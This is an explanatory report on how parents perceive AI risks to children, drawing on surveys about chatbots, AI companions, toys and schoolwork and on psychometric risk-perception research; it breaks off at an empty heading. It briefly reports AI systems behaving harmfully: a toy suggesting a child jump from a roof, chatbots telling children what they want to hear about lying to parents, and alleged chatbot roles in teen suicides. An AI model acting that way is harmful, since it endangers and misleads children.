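# How parents perceive AI risks to children, and what that means for policy

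## What are the AI risks to children that parents are asked about?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in 2022, pollsters have asked thousands of parents how they think artificial intelligence (AI) might affect their children. Most of the questions concern generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The answers are hard to interpret without knowing which products children use and what can go wrong with them. It also helps to know what each question measures, because headlines often conflate different measurements.

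### How children meet AI

Chatbots get most of the attention. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 pairs of one parent and one teenager aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Of the teenagers, 64% said they use chatbots, though a smaller share of parents thought their teenager did. About three in ten teenagers said they use them daily. More than half had used one to look up information or get help with schoolwork, and 47% had used one for fun.

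For younger children, the figures depend heavily on who answers. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 3,054 American parents of a child aged 12 or under. In the survey's table *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, 3% of parents of 5- to 7-year-olds said their child used a chatbot, as did 7% of parents of 8- to 10-year-olds and 15% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds. Voice assistants were far more common, at 37% across all ages up to 12.

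Children report much more chatbot use than parents do. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns on technology policy, commissioned a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Its report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. In a second survey in October, the share was 36% among 9-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The October figures for under-13s are probably lower than the March ones because the later survey, as Common Sense Media (2026) describes it, was about free time. The gap between these figures and Pew's 15% is harder to explain. Ten months of rapid adoption account for some of it,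 and Pew relied on what parents knew.

The March report also includes a higher figure, 86%, for children who use "AI" of any kind. That figure counts the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, which a child can see without choosing to use AI.

*Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a figure of 56% for 8- to 17-year-olds and 66% for those aged 16 and 17. It also reports that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend.

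An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some apps are built only for this, such as Nomi, which lets users create companions with their own backstories. The figure that journalists and campaigners quote most comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Michael Robb, who led the research, gives the exact share as 72% of 1,060 teenagers. The definition was broad, however, and Robb's list of companion products includes Meta's assistant, which is built into Instagram and WhatsApp, alongside apps like Nomi. When McClain and colleagues asked about particular activities instead, 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The 72% therefore greatly overstates the share of teenagers with an AI friend.

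Schoolwork is a much more ordinary route. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork. Some of this use is on devices that parents did not buy and may never see. In the March survey, 44% of the children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet, and 38% had used AI learning tools, such as the tutoring program Khanmigo. In a poll of 1,578 parents reported in THE Journal's *Research* (2025), close to a third said that their child, aged 8 or younger, had used AI for learning. Of the parents whose children had used AI tools, 55% saw no effect on the child's understanding of school material.

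AI toys are a newer product that holds spoken conversations with a child and often presents itself as a friend. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) describes a December 2025 poll of 1,004 American parents of children up to age 8, in which 49% had bought such a toy or were considering one. The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reported higher ownership in Britain, where a British Standards Institution poll found that half of children aged 16 and under had an AI toy or learning device, but that category included smart tablets.

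In the remaining route, someone else uses AI to harm the child. A classmate or a stranger can use an image generator to turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual picture, or copy the child's voice from a short recording. Children can be victims without doing anything themselves, so their rates of AI use are a poor measure of this risk. Those rates do give some indication of the tools available to classmates, since 41% of the children in the March survey had used an AI image or video generator.

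### Five groups of harm

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, tried to catalogue everything that can go wrong. They read 344 chat logs from young users, 30,305 posts and comments on the forum site Reddit and 153 reports of AI incidents, and came out with 84 separate risks. No pollster could put 84 risks to a parent. The harms that matter most in polls and in policy debate fall into five groups:

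- Sexual exploitation with AI-made images. A student at Lancaster Country Day School in the United States generated and shared nude images of nearly 50 female classmates, as Yu and colleagues recount.
- Self-harm and other mental-health harm linked to chatbots. A 14-year-old died by suicide after long conversations with an AI companion, another of the cases in Yu and colleagues' paper.
- Emotional dependence. In a British survey by Internet Matters (2025), an online-safety organisation, 12% of the children who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to.
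- Weaker learning. In Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey, 39% of the teenagers who used AI felt they were missing out on learning when it completed their assignments.
- Misuse of children's data. A talking toy records a child's voice in the bedroom, and the manufacturer passes the recording to another company or uses it to train an AI system.

Sexual images of children, including ones that somebody has generated or altered with AI, are also known as child sexual abuse material, or CSAM.

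These examples rest on very different kinds of evidence. The school case is an event with identifiable victims. The suicide came after the conversations, but whether the chatbot contributed to it is a separate question, and one also before the courts. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, parents who have sued OpenAI and the companion company Character.AI allege that chatbots played a role in their teenagers' suicides. The learning example is a feeling that teenagers reported about themselves, and the data example describes what could happen.

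The five groups overlap and don't cover every risk. A lonely child who comes to depend on an AI companion and then harms himself belongs in two of them, while some risks in Yu and colleagues' catalogue, such as biased output, fit in none. None of the catalogue's six main headings is for schooling, perhaps because its sources included incident reports, which would not usually record a pupil's failure to learn to write an essay.

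### Hazard, exposure and harm

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Exposure is a child's contact with a hazard. Harm is any injury, loss or distress that results.

Tests of AI toys show why it matters to distinguish hazard, exposure and harm. Common Sense Media's researchers tried three toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) using test accounts, and judged 27% of the responses inappropriate. One toy suggested jumping from a tree, a bench or a roof, which is evidence of a hazard. A child who owns the toy and hears the suggestion has been exposed to the hazard, and harm occurs only if the child is frightened, or jumps and gets hurt. Bondu's makers told customers that they had received no reports of unsafe behaviour in 18 months of trials with thousands of families. Both claims can be true, because the researchers measured what the toys can say and the company counted complaints.

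Complaints are a poor measure of exposure. In the March survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen one produce something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

All the usage rates above measure exposure at most. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, then 64% have had contact with a product that might harm some of them. The 17% also measures exposure, although to something worse. Even figures that seem to show harm may not show that AI caused it. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. It warned that one survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonely, lonely children turn to AI, or something else explains both.

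### Likelihood, severity, worry and support for a rule

Pollsters can ask parents how likely they think a harm is, or how bad it would be if it happened. Researchers call these two judgements together perceived risk. Pollsters can also ask how worried parents are, usually reported as "concern", or whether they favour a particular law or school rule, which is policy support. A headline saying that parents "fear" something could be based on any of these four questions.

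Elena is an invented parent with a 13-year-old daughter. In a long interview, she would describe three risks over the next year as follows.

| Risk to her daughter | Chance | How bad (0 to 10) | Worry | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate makes a nude image of her with AI | 1 in 200 | 9 | High | Criminal penalties: in favour |
| Chatbots weaken her writing | 1 in 2 | 3 | Some | School ban on chatbots: against |
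| A company misuses her voice recordings | 4 in 5 | 1 | None | Compulsory deletion: in favour |

Elena will pick the voice recordings if asked which of these is most likely, and the image if asked which would be worst or which worries her. A risk analyst who multiplied chance by severity would instead rank weaker writing first, at 1.5 (0.5 × 3), followed by the recordings at 0.8 and the image at 0.045. Elena could fairly object that this calculation treats a rating of 9 as three times as bad as a rating of 3, when she may think a sexual image of her daughter is hundreds of times worse than a weak essay. If she rates it more than a hundred times worse, the image would rank first.

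Her views on rules don't follow any of these orderings. She opposes the school ban despite some worry, because she expects her daughter to need AI at work. She supports compulsory deletion, though she isn't worried at all, because she would lose nothing by it.

Real parents show similar gaps, including between their stated concerns and what they buy. In the American toy poll, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 83% of parents were at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information and 49% had bought or considered an AI toy, so at least 32% must be in both groups. In the British Standards Institution's poll, 75% of parents were concerned about data vulnerabilities and unwanted content, yet 54% would let a child play unsupervised with an AI toy, according to The Independent's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device* (2026).

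Some questions fit none of the four types. McClain and colleagues asked parents whether they would be "OK" with their teenager using a chatbot for various purposes, and 58% said no to emotional support or advice. That answer is a judgement about what is acceptable. A parent might give it out of fear or from a belief that comfort should come from people, and a legislator cannot tell from it whether the same parent wants a ban.

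### Why the polls matter

Governments and campaigners use these surveys as evidence. The British government commissioned the research company Savanta to survey parents and children about social media, to inform policy that might include a ban for under-16s. The survey was not about AI, but parents' views on the harms of AI and the likely effect of each rule can likewise become part of the case for or against that rule. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 867 in 2026, proposing a four-year moratorium on companion products for children. CapRadio reported that Common Sense Media's toy findings, published together with its poll of parents, were adding to existing calls for regulation.

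Organisations that run these polls are often advocates too. Common Sense Media produced many of the American figures above, and it lobbies on the issues they cover. In March 2026, working with two polling firms, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that parents and children aged 12 to 17 disagreed about using AI but agreed that safeguards were needed. It also uses survey results in arguments about school rules. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. Common Sense Media presented this as a sign that bans were not closing the safety gaps. Its advocacy does not make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check the survey questions.

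Survey figures are also cited on topics that the survey questions didn't cover. *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys* (Branch, 2025), a memo published before Christmas 2025 for the campaign group Public Citizen, cited Pew for the claim that one in ten parents say their 5- to 12-year-old uses chatbots, though the figure in Pew's table is 8%. It also cited Common Sense Media's figure that "nearly 3 in 4" teenagers had used AI companions, and presented both as signs of a trend that toy companies were eager to join. Both figures measure exposure to AI, and neither is about toys.

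## What worries parents most about AI and their children?

Parents object most strongly to chatbots that take the place of a friend or therapist, though most accept AI for finding information or having fun. Many also worry about cheating, unsafe content and what companies do with children's data. No survey in this report covers all five groups of harm, so ranking parents' worries requires combining polls that asked different questions of different people.

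### Which uses of chatbots parents accept

Pew Research Center's autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 parents of teenagers gives the most detail on everyday uses of AI. Pew asked parents which of eight uses they would be "okay" with, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

| Use | Yes (%) | No (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79 | 6 | 11 |
| Fun or entertainment | 69 | 11 | 16 |
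| Creating or editing images or videos | 66 | 14 | 15 |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 64 | 19 | 13 |
| Help with schoolwork | 58 | 23 | 15 |
| Getting news | 50 | 24 | 21 |
| Casual conversation | 28 | 45 | 23 |
| Emotional support or advice | 18 | 58 | 20 |

These are percentages of all parents, including the 4% who had never heard of chatbots and so were not asked the question. Pew also published the figures without that 4%, so some articles may put opposition to emotional support at 60% rather than 58%.

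Emotional support was the only chatbot use that a majority of parents rejected. Casual conversation came next, ahead of news, although small talk sounds harmless and a false news story could badly mislead a teenager. Parents seem to object most when a chatbot takes over something a person would normally do, rather than when a wrong answer would do the most damage. About a fifth were unsure about news, conversation and emotional support, so opinion on these could still change a good deal.

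### Emotional support and mental health

Opposition looks even stronger when parents are asked about treatment. In November 2025, researchers from Harvard Medical School, Boston Children's Hospital and the research institute RAND surveyed 572 American parents with a child aged 5 to 17, and published the results a year later in *JAMA Pediatrics*. According to *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026), 76% of the parents were "not comfortable at all" or "not too comfortable" with AI-powered treatment for their children, and about 24% were somewhat or very comfortable.

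The gap between this 76% and Pew's 58% mostly disappears when only definite answers are counted. Pew let parents say they were not sure, and a fifth did. Of those who said yes or no, 76% said no (58 ÷ (58 + 18)). The exact match is partly luck, since one question was about advice for teenagers and the other about treatment for children as young as five. But in both surveys, roughly three in four parents with a clear view were against.

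The *JAMA Pediatrics* survey also found that, in AI-led therapy, parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, the chatbot's empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and confidentiality. They cared less about cost, flexible scheduling and waiting times, which a chatbot could most obviously improve. Young patients in Massachusetts wait an average of four months for an assessment, therapy or a prescription. If parents' answers reflect the choices they would make, a cheaper or faster chatbot would win over few of them, and good evidence of accurate diagnosis might win over more.

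Parents were more comfortable with AI-led therapy for their children if they would accept it for themselves, if they expected AI to do at least as well as a human professional, or if their child had received behavioural therapy in the past year. Perhaps parents in the last group had faced waiting lists, or were more at ease with therapy of any kind. Everyday use of chatbots, by parent or child, was not associated with comfort, which counts against the idea that parents will become more comfortable as they get used to ChatGPT. But with only 572 parents, the researchers could have missed a weak association.

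Neither survey measures fear of self-harm separately. A parent who dislikes AI therapy may fear a dangerous reply to a suicidal child, or may just doubt that software can help.

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that children and adults were both turning to chatbots for companionship. The regulator surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety education group. This latest British research on companionship measures use, so it cannot show how many parents worry about AI companions.

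Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), considers risks that go beyond individual harmful messages, according to a summary by Children of the Digital Age. A chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, so the problem may lie in how a relationship develops over months, even if no single reply is objectionable. A child might, for example, start asking a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends and stop talking to the friends. A parent who read a few of the messages would see nothing wrong, and a survey question about "inappropriate content" would miss the problem too.

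### Cheating and weaker learning

Cheating is parents' most common top concern about AI in school. Child Trends, an American research organisation, surveyed 720 parents and caregivers of 12- to 18-year-olds in December 2025 and asked them to rank their concerns about AI in their child's education. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports that more than one in four put academic honesty first. It ranked above data privacy, harm to learning, misinformation, weaker ties with teachers and classmates, and poor training or guidance. About one in ten parents named no top concern.

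The ranking may understate worry about learning. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay has cheated and has also missed the practice of writing one, so a parent upset by this could reasonably choose either cheating or learning as their concern.

In November 2025, Lake Research Partners polled 1,244 American parents for Common Sense Media about the ethics of using AI for school assignments. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports that 52% thought it unethical and 32% thought it innovative and worth encouraging. In a parallel survey of teenagers, 52% were for encouraging it and 34% were for consequences. A larger share of parents, 58%, told Pew they would accept "help with schoolwork", perhaps because help can mean explaining how to divide fractions, whereas a question about assignments brings to mind a chatbot doing the work.

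American parents are more evenly divided on whether AI will make their children learn less. In the Child Trends survey, 34.0% expected AI to help the quality of their child's education in the long run, 36.2% expected harm and 17.4% didn't know. In the Lake poll, 41% expected a positive effect on learning. Larger shares worried about more distant effects, with 70% worried that AI may make children less creative and 57% that it will make it harder for their own children to find jobs. Neither worry fits neatly into the five groups of harm, and the one about jobs isn't really about children's use of AI.

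Parents in continental Europe were gloomier about AI's effect on learning. Common Sense Media had YouGov put its questions to 557 parents online in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain in April 2026. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% expected a positive effect on learning in school and 48% a negative one. On assignments, the parents were close to the Americans, with 49% calling AI use unethical. They were less worried about work; 36% thought AI would make their child's job search harder.

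British parents sound more hopeful, but they were asked about teaching. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, commissioned Survation to survey 1,251 parents of under-18s from 17 to 22 December 2025. In the TUC's *Parents and unions agree*, 47% thought AI would enhance teaching and support in schools and 23% thought it would diminish them. Parents can expect AI to help teachers plan lessons and still expect it to make pupils think less. Half of the parents also had concerns about AI in schools, mainly about safety and wellbeing, data privacy, reliance on screens, and the loss of teachers' autonomy and professional judgement. Teachers' autonomy is an unusual topic in polls of parents, but a natural one for unions to ask about. The TUC used the results to argue that educators should have a say at every stage of adopting AI.

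### Unsafe content and impersonation

More mothers worry about unsafe content than about learning. Count on Mothers, an American research firm, worked with researchers from the University of Chicago and University College London to survey 2,290 mothers with at least one child under 21 at home between 20 October and 30 November 2025. About two-thirds named exposure to unsafe or inappropriate content as a top concern, according to *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026). Just over half worried that their children would struggle to tell real information or people from fake ones, and a similar share worried about behaviour and emotional well-being. Slightly fewer, 47%, worried about learning and child development.

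The Count on Mothers findings are consistent with those of Child Trends, which asked only about education, where cheating is an obvious worry. Count on Mothers asked about AI in children's lives generally.

None of these results directly measures parents' fear that someone will make sexual images of their child. "Unsafe content" covers what a child might see, not images that someone else makes of the child. The closest measure is in the four-country European survey, where 86% of parents were concerned about the use of AI to impersonate children and teenagers, though impersonation also includes cloning a voice for a phone scam. Pew's question was about images that teenagers make themselves. The 66% of parents who said yes may have been thinking of harmless images such as birthday cards, and could be as afraid as other parents of what a classmate might make.

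YouGov's *Media Literacy Parents' Study* (2026), commissioned by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 1,105 parents of 8- to 14-year-olds in Great Britain between 23 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. It contains no findings about AI, but it asked parents to pick up to three kinds of online platform where they were most concerned about their child coming across harmful or misleading content. Media-sharing platforms such as TikTok and social networks such as Instagram each drew 49%, gaming platforms 33%, messaging apps 27% and discussion forums 10%.

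The study did not list chatbots as an option, so the 2% who chose "other" are not evidence that British parents are relaxed about them. Some of the concern about Instagram or WhatsApp may also be about Meta's built-in assistant. The study is a useful measure of what else parents of this age group worry about online, but a minister could not use it to decide whether AI deserves more attention than TikTok.

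### Children's data

Large majorities of parents say they worry about data privacy, but it is their top worry in few surveys. In the Common Sense Media poll of November 2025, 84% of American parents were worried about AI misusing children's data, as were 76% of the children and teenagers. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 86% of parents in Europe were concerned about AI collecting personal information without permission.

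The European survey tested six harms, including biased information and the impersonation of public figures, and between 84% and 87% of parents were concerned about each one. The margin of error is about four points, so the six are effectively tied. Parents who say yes to everything on a list may be uneasy about AI as a whole, and a regulator cannot use their answers to decide which harm to tackle first. When Child Trends made parents choose, privacy ranked below cheating.

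Parents have firmer views when asked about a specific practice. Klein notes that in the annual PDK poll on education in June 2025, nearly seven in ten parents opposed schools using AI software to store and analyse students' grades, assessment data or other personal information. Many know little about these practices. In the Count on Mothers survey, 39% of mothers either didn't know that technology tools collected their children's data or didn't understand how. Another 41% tried to keep up but had gaps in their knowledge, and only one in five felt able to judge the privacy risks and guard against them. Some of the worry is about not knowing what happens to the data, so clearer disclosure might reduce it even if what companies collect stayed the same.

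### Religion and family honour in Saudi Arabia

The surveys so far come from the United States and Europe, and their lists of harms reflect that. Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, looked for worries that such lists leave out. They interviewed 13 parents, 10 teachers and 8 young people in Saudi Arabia, and analysed 736 posts from Reddit and 1,262 from X. They recruited the participants, who all used generative AI, through personal contacts, so the study shows what kinds of worry exist but not how common they are.

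Religion was a prominent concern. Parents and teachers discouraged children from putting religious questions to chatbots, and social media users described ChatGPT altering a verse of the Qur'an and giving a false ruling that drinking water is allowed during the fast. Accuracy was not the only issue. One parent let her children search Google for religious rulings but not ask ChatGPT, reasoning that Google's confusing mass of links would send them back to their parents or to someone more knowledgeable. A chatbot gives one confident answer, so the child has no reason to ask anyone else.

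Parents had a similar worry about morals. They said children asked the chatbot whether it is fine to lie to parents, or whether their mother deserves respect, and that it usually gave an agreeable answer. American parents' dislike of emotional support from chatbots is similar, since in both cases software takes over part of a parent's role. In Saudi Arabia the fear extends to the family's standing, and a chatbot's sympathy during a family quarrel can look like encouragement to disobey.

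Privacy also has a wider meaning there, because a child who tells a chatbot about their parents' separation or uploads a family photograph exposes the whole family and may damage its honour. Sharing accounts to save money increases the risk. One user who had bought access to a shared ChatGPT account found a girl's pictures and someone's medical information in the chat history. A standard survey item about "companies misusing data" would not capture this exposure, because the people who see the data are strangers or siblings.

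### What parents hope for

Few parents want to keep AI away from their children altogether. When Child Trends asked how schools should teach responsible AI use, 57.6% of parents wanted it in all classes, 28.8% wanted it only in particular classes such as computer science, and 13.5% did not want schools to teach it at all. In the Lake poll, a smaller majority of 52% agreed that schools have a responsibility to teach students to use AI. The word "responsible" probably explains some of the difference, because many parents who dislike the idea of lessons in using AI would welcome lessons in not cheating with it. The question in the four-country survey also mentioned responsible use, and 66% agreed.

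Parents' hopes seem to rest on a belief that AI is coming anyway. Nearly two in three American parents in the Common Sense Media poll thought AI would change the world as dramatically as the internet and electricity, as did 66% of the European parents. Kaitlyn Regehr of University College London, a co-author of the Count on Mothers report, said the mothers worried about schools' emphasis on technology but thought their children needed to learn AI for their careers. About a third of the mothers were open to AI in schools if it came with oversight and safety standards, and 20% wanted schools to limit children's exposure. Only 6% saw AI as a "positive force" that children should learn to use. That 6% is a poor measure of hope, since a hopeful mother who also wanted safeguards would have fitted better in the group that was open to AI with oversight.

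### Which parents worry more

The clearest recurring difference among parents is by income. Higher-income parents seem more hopeful about AI, but not less worried. In the Pew survey, 83% of parents in households earning $75,000 or more a year were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, compared with about seven in ten of those earning less (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *What parents say about their teen's AI use*). Better-off parents were also more open to their teenager using chatbots for fun. In the TUC's British poll, parents with higher incomes were more likely to expect AI to improve education, but half of parents had concerns about AI in schools, regardless of income.

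The pattern reverses for emotional support, at least in Pew's data, where 30% of lower-income parents were comfortable with it, compared with 18% of all parents. Perhaps chatbots appeal more to families who cannot easily pay for a counsellor. The *JAMA Pediatrics* survey offers little support for that idea, since cost ranked low on parents' lists, though poorer parents could have ranked it higher than parents overall. Black parents were also more comfortable with emotional support than Hispanic or White parents, and more comfortable with teenagers getting news from chatbots (65%, against about half). McClain and colleagues report income and race separately, but the two are correlated in the United States, so either could explain part of the other's apparent effect.

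Other differences appear in only one study each. In the TUC's poll, better-educated parents and those with first-hand experience of private schools were more confident that they understood AI, and viewed its effect on education more favourably. Parents of children with special educational needs were more worried than average that AI would weaken the relationship between teacher and pupil. Della Volpe and colleagues found that average concern across their six harms was 78% among Danish parents and 88% among Dutch and Polish parents. With about 140 parents in each country, a ten-point gap is only just large enough to take seriously.

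There is little evidence on whether mothers worry more than fathers. Count on Mothers surveyed no fathers. YouGov's study for the British government found that 44% of mothers and 36% of fathers were very confident that they knew which online platforms their children used, but that question was about social media, video and gaming, and it did not measure worry.

Claims of agreement across political parties are common and mostly concern policy support. Common Sense Media reported that parents of both American parties back legislative safeguards on AI. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, reported in its *NPU Poll* (2026) that eight in ten parents across party lines wanted Congress to pass meaningful child protections. It announced the result in a press release attacking a bill it considered too weak. In Britain, the TUC found that most supporters of every party trusted educators to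 make decisions about AI in schools. None of these results shows how worry about AI differs by party.

Count on Mothers comes closest to making a claim about worry. Its sample was about 30% conservative, 28% liberal and 40% moderate, and Regehr said that concern about their children's future was one thing these mothers could agree on. But the report did not break down its results by political group. The overall figure for worry about unsafe content would have been about two-thirds even if only half of the conservative mothers had worried about it, compared with 74% of the others.

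## Why do some risks frighten parents more than others?

Elena, the invented mother, ranked her three risks by how much they worried her, and her order differed from a risk analyst's. Psychologists have studied such mismatches since the 1970s, mostly by asking adults about hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. Their theories lead to fairly definite predictions about parents and AI, but researchers have tested few of these predictions on parents.

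### Dread and unknown risk

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published a study of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Researchers now call the study's approach the psychometric paradigm. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), who applied it to threats to the natural environment, describe four steps. Researchers list some hazards, choose scales that might matter to people, have people rate every hazard on every scale, and use statistics to look for a few dimensions behind the ratings.

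Participants in the 1978 study rated risks on nine scales from 1 to 7. They judged whether people take on a risk voluntarily, whether death would be immediate or delayed, and how well scientists and the people exposed understand it. They also judged how new the risk is, how far skill or care can prevent harm, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The last two scales covered how likely a mishap is to be fatal and whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it at gut level.

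The statistical step is factor analysis, which identifies groups of measurements that rise and fall together. Suppose a school has every pupil's marks in six subjects. Pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry and physics, and pupils who do well in French tend to do well in history and English. An analyst could replace the six marks with two scores, one for each group of subjects, and lose little information. The analyst infers the two underlying abilities from the pattern of marks, rather than measuring them directly, and has to choose names for them.

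With hazards, the nine scales take the place of the subjects and the 30 hazards that of the pupils. Each scale gets a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the scale follows that factor. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in August 2013 with 75 American adults and the same 30 hazards. The loadings from both studies are below.

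| Quality of the hazard | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known to people exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
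| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Slovic called them unknown risk, which is how new and poorly understood a hazard seems, and dread risk, which is how catastrophic and uncontrollable it seems. These labels fit the 2013 results better than the 1978 results. In 1978, gut-level dread was slightly more closely related to the unknown factor than to the "dread" factor, which Fischhoff and his colleagues had at first named "severity".

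Nobody seems to have asked parents to rate AI harms on these nine scales, so these placements are partly guesses. A suicide that follows long conversations with a chatbot should sit high on dread, because it is fatal and parents may feel unable to prevent it. A sexual image that a classmate makes of a girl should also sit high, because she never agreed to the risk and can't remove it by being careful. Weaker writing should sit lower, because it develops slowly, isn't fatal, and parents can read the essays themselves. Misuse of voice recordings would probably sit high on unknown risk and low on dread.

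Parents' poll answers partly fit this. In the Count on Mothers survey, more mothers worried about unsafe content than about learning. Cheating topped the Child Trends ranking, but nothing on that list was especially dreadful.

The unknown dimension is harder to apply. From the 2013 ratings, Fox-Glassman and Weber estimated that

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread score − 4.48 × unknown score

and this equation explained about 60% of the differences between hazards. The minus sign means that participants rated better-known hazards as riskier, which contradicts the common idea that people fear what they don't understand. Handguns and smoking may explain it, since everyone knows how they kill. Yet when Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine scales separately, newer hazards came out as riskier. With 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, neither result is stable enough to show whether the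 novelty of chatbots should frighten anyone.

The little evidence from parents suggests that poor understanding of AI matters to them. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 10 American parents about AI that would join in children's make-believe. The parents opposed the idea unless they clearly understood how the AI works and how it would affect their children in the long run. The sample is too small to show how common that view is.

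### Does dread make people want rules?

In a 1987 review in *Science*, Slovic reported that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risks reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' risk ratings instead followed expected deaths per year. If this pattern holds for AI, support for a law would depend more on how dreadful the harm seems than on how many children it affects.

The evidence that people want more protection from hazards they see as riskier is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 1978 study, participants said how many times safer each hazard would have to be before they found it acceptable, and the instructions explained that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation. Participants wanted larger safety improvements for the hazards they rated riskier, with a correlation of 0.75 or 0.66 depending on the group. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations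 of only 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small study. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 hazards, yet participants on average said that their risk was about right.

That average may hide disagreement among participants. If one participant wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would accept them being ten times riskier, the geometric mean of their answers is exactly 1, meaning "acceptable as it is". Fox-Glassman and Weber offer other explanations too, including that many of the hazards had become safer since 1978.

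Most adults favour legal rules for AI, even if they think current regulation is too strict. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 72.9% of people who held that view supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 93.4% of those who thought regulation wasn't strict enough. Because support is so broad, fear can explain only a small part of it.

### Objections to the psychometric paradigm

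Critics have long objected that factor analysis of this kind works on averages. Researchers average all the participants' ratings of each risk on each scale, such as how new pesticides are, and analyse only those averages. This hides differences between people and can make the scales look more closely related than they are in any one person's mind. Participants did disagree about perceived risk. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, their ratings scored 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 among the more varied participants of 2013.

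Fox-Glassman and Weber accept the point, but reply that averages still give a broad view of many hazards at once, and say they needed the original method to make a fair comparison. That seems right, and averages can help explain why a population fears nuclear power more than skiing, but they cannot explain why one parent fears chatbots and her neighbour doesn't. To explain that, researchers need to group people rather than hazards. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted American adults in a Pew survey into profiles according to how they saw AI's risks and benefits. A similar analysis of parents would help a school board, which may face several groups with different views and no typical parent.

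Critics also object that factor analysis can only find dimensions among the scales researchers choose. The original scales suit accidents and poisons. Researchers told participants to think about the risk of dying, which is irrelevant when a child stops learning to write, and no scale covers whether a machine should do something at all. That question may be much of what bothers parents about AI companions. The parents whom Oh and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to have an appropriate role in play, as well as technical safeguards and parental control. Most parents in the Pew survey rejected emotional support from chatbots, and the Saudi parents who discouraged religious questions were worried about more than wrong answers.

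The usual reply is that the same two dimensions keep appearing. People also ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order of risk in 2013 as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83). *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) partly supports this reply. It found that catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences consistently went together, as did being unknown to the public and to scientists. But for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. This matters for parents because many feel they lack control over their child's exposure. The method allows researchers to address this by adding or changing scales to suit the subject.

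### What comes easily to mind

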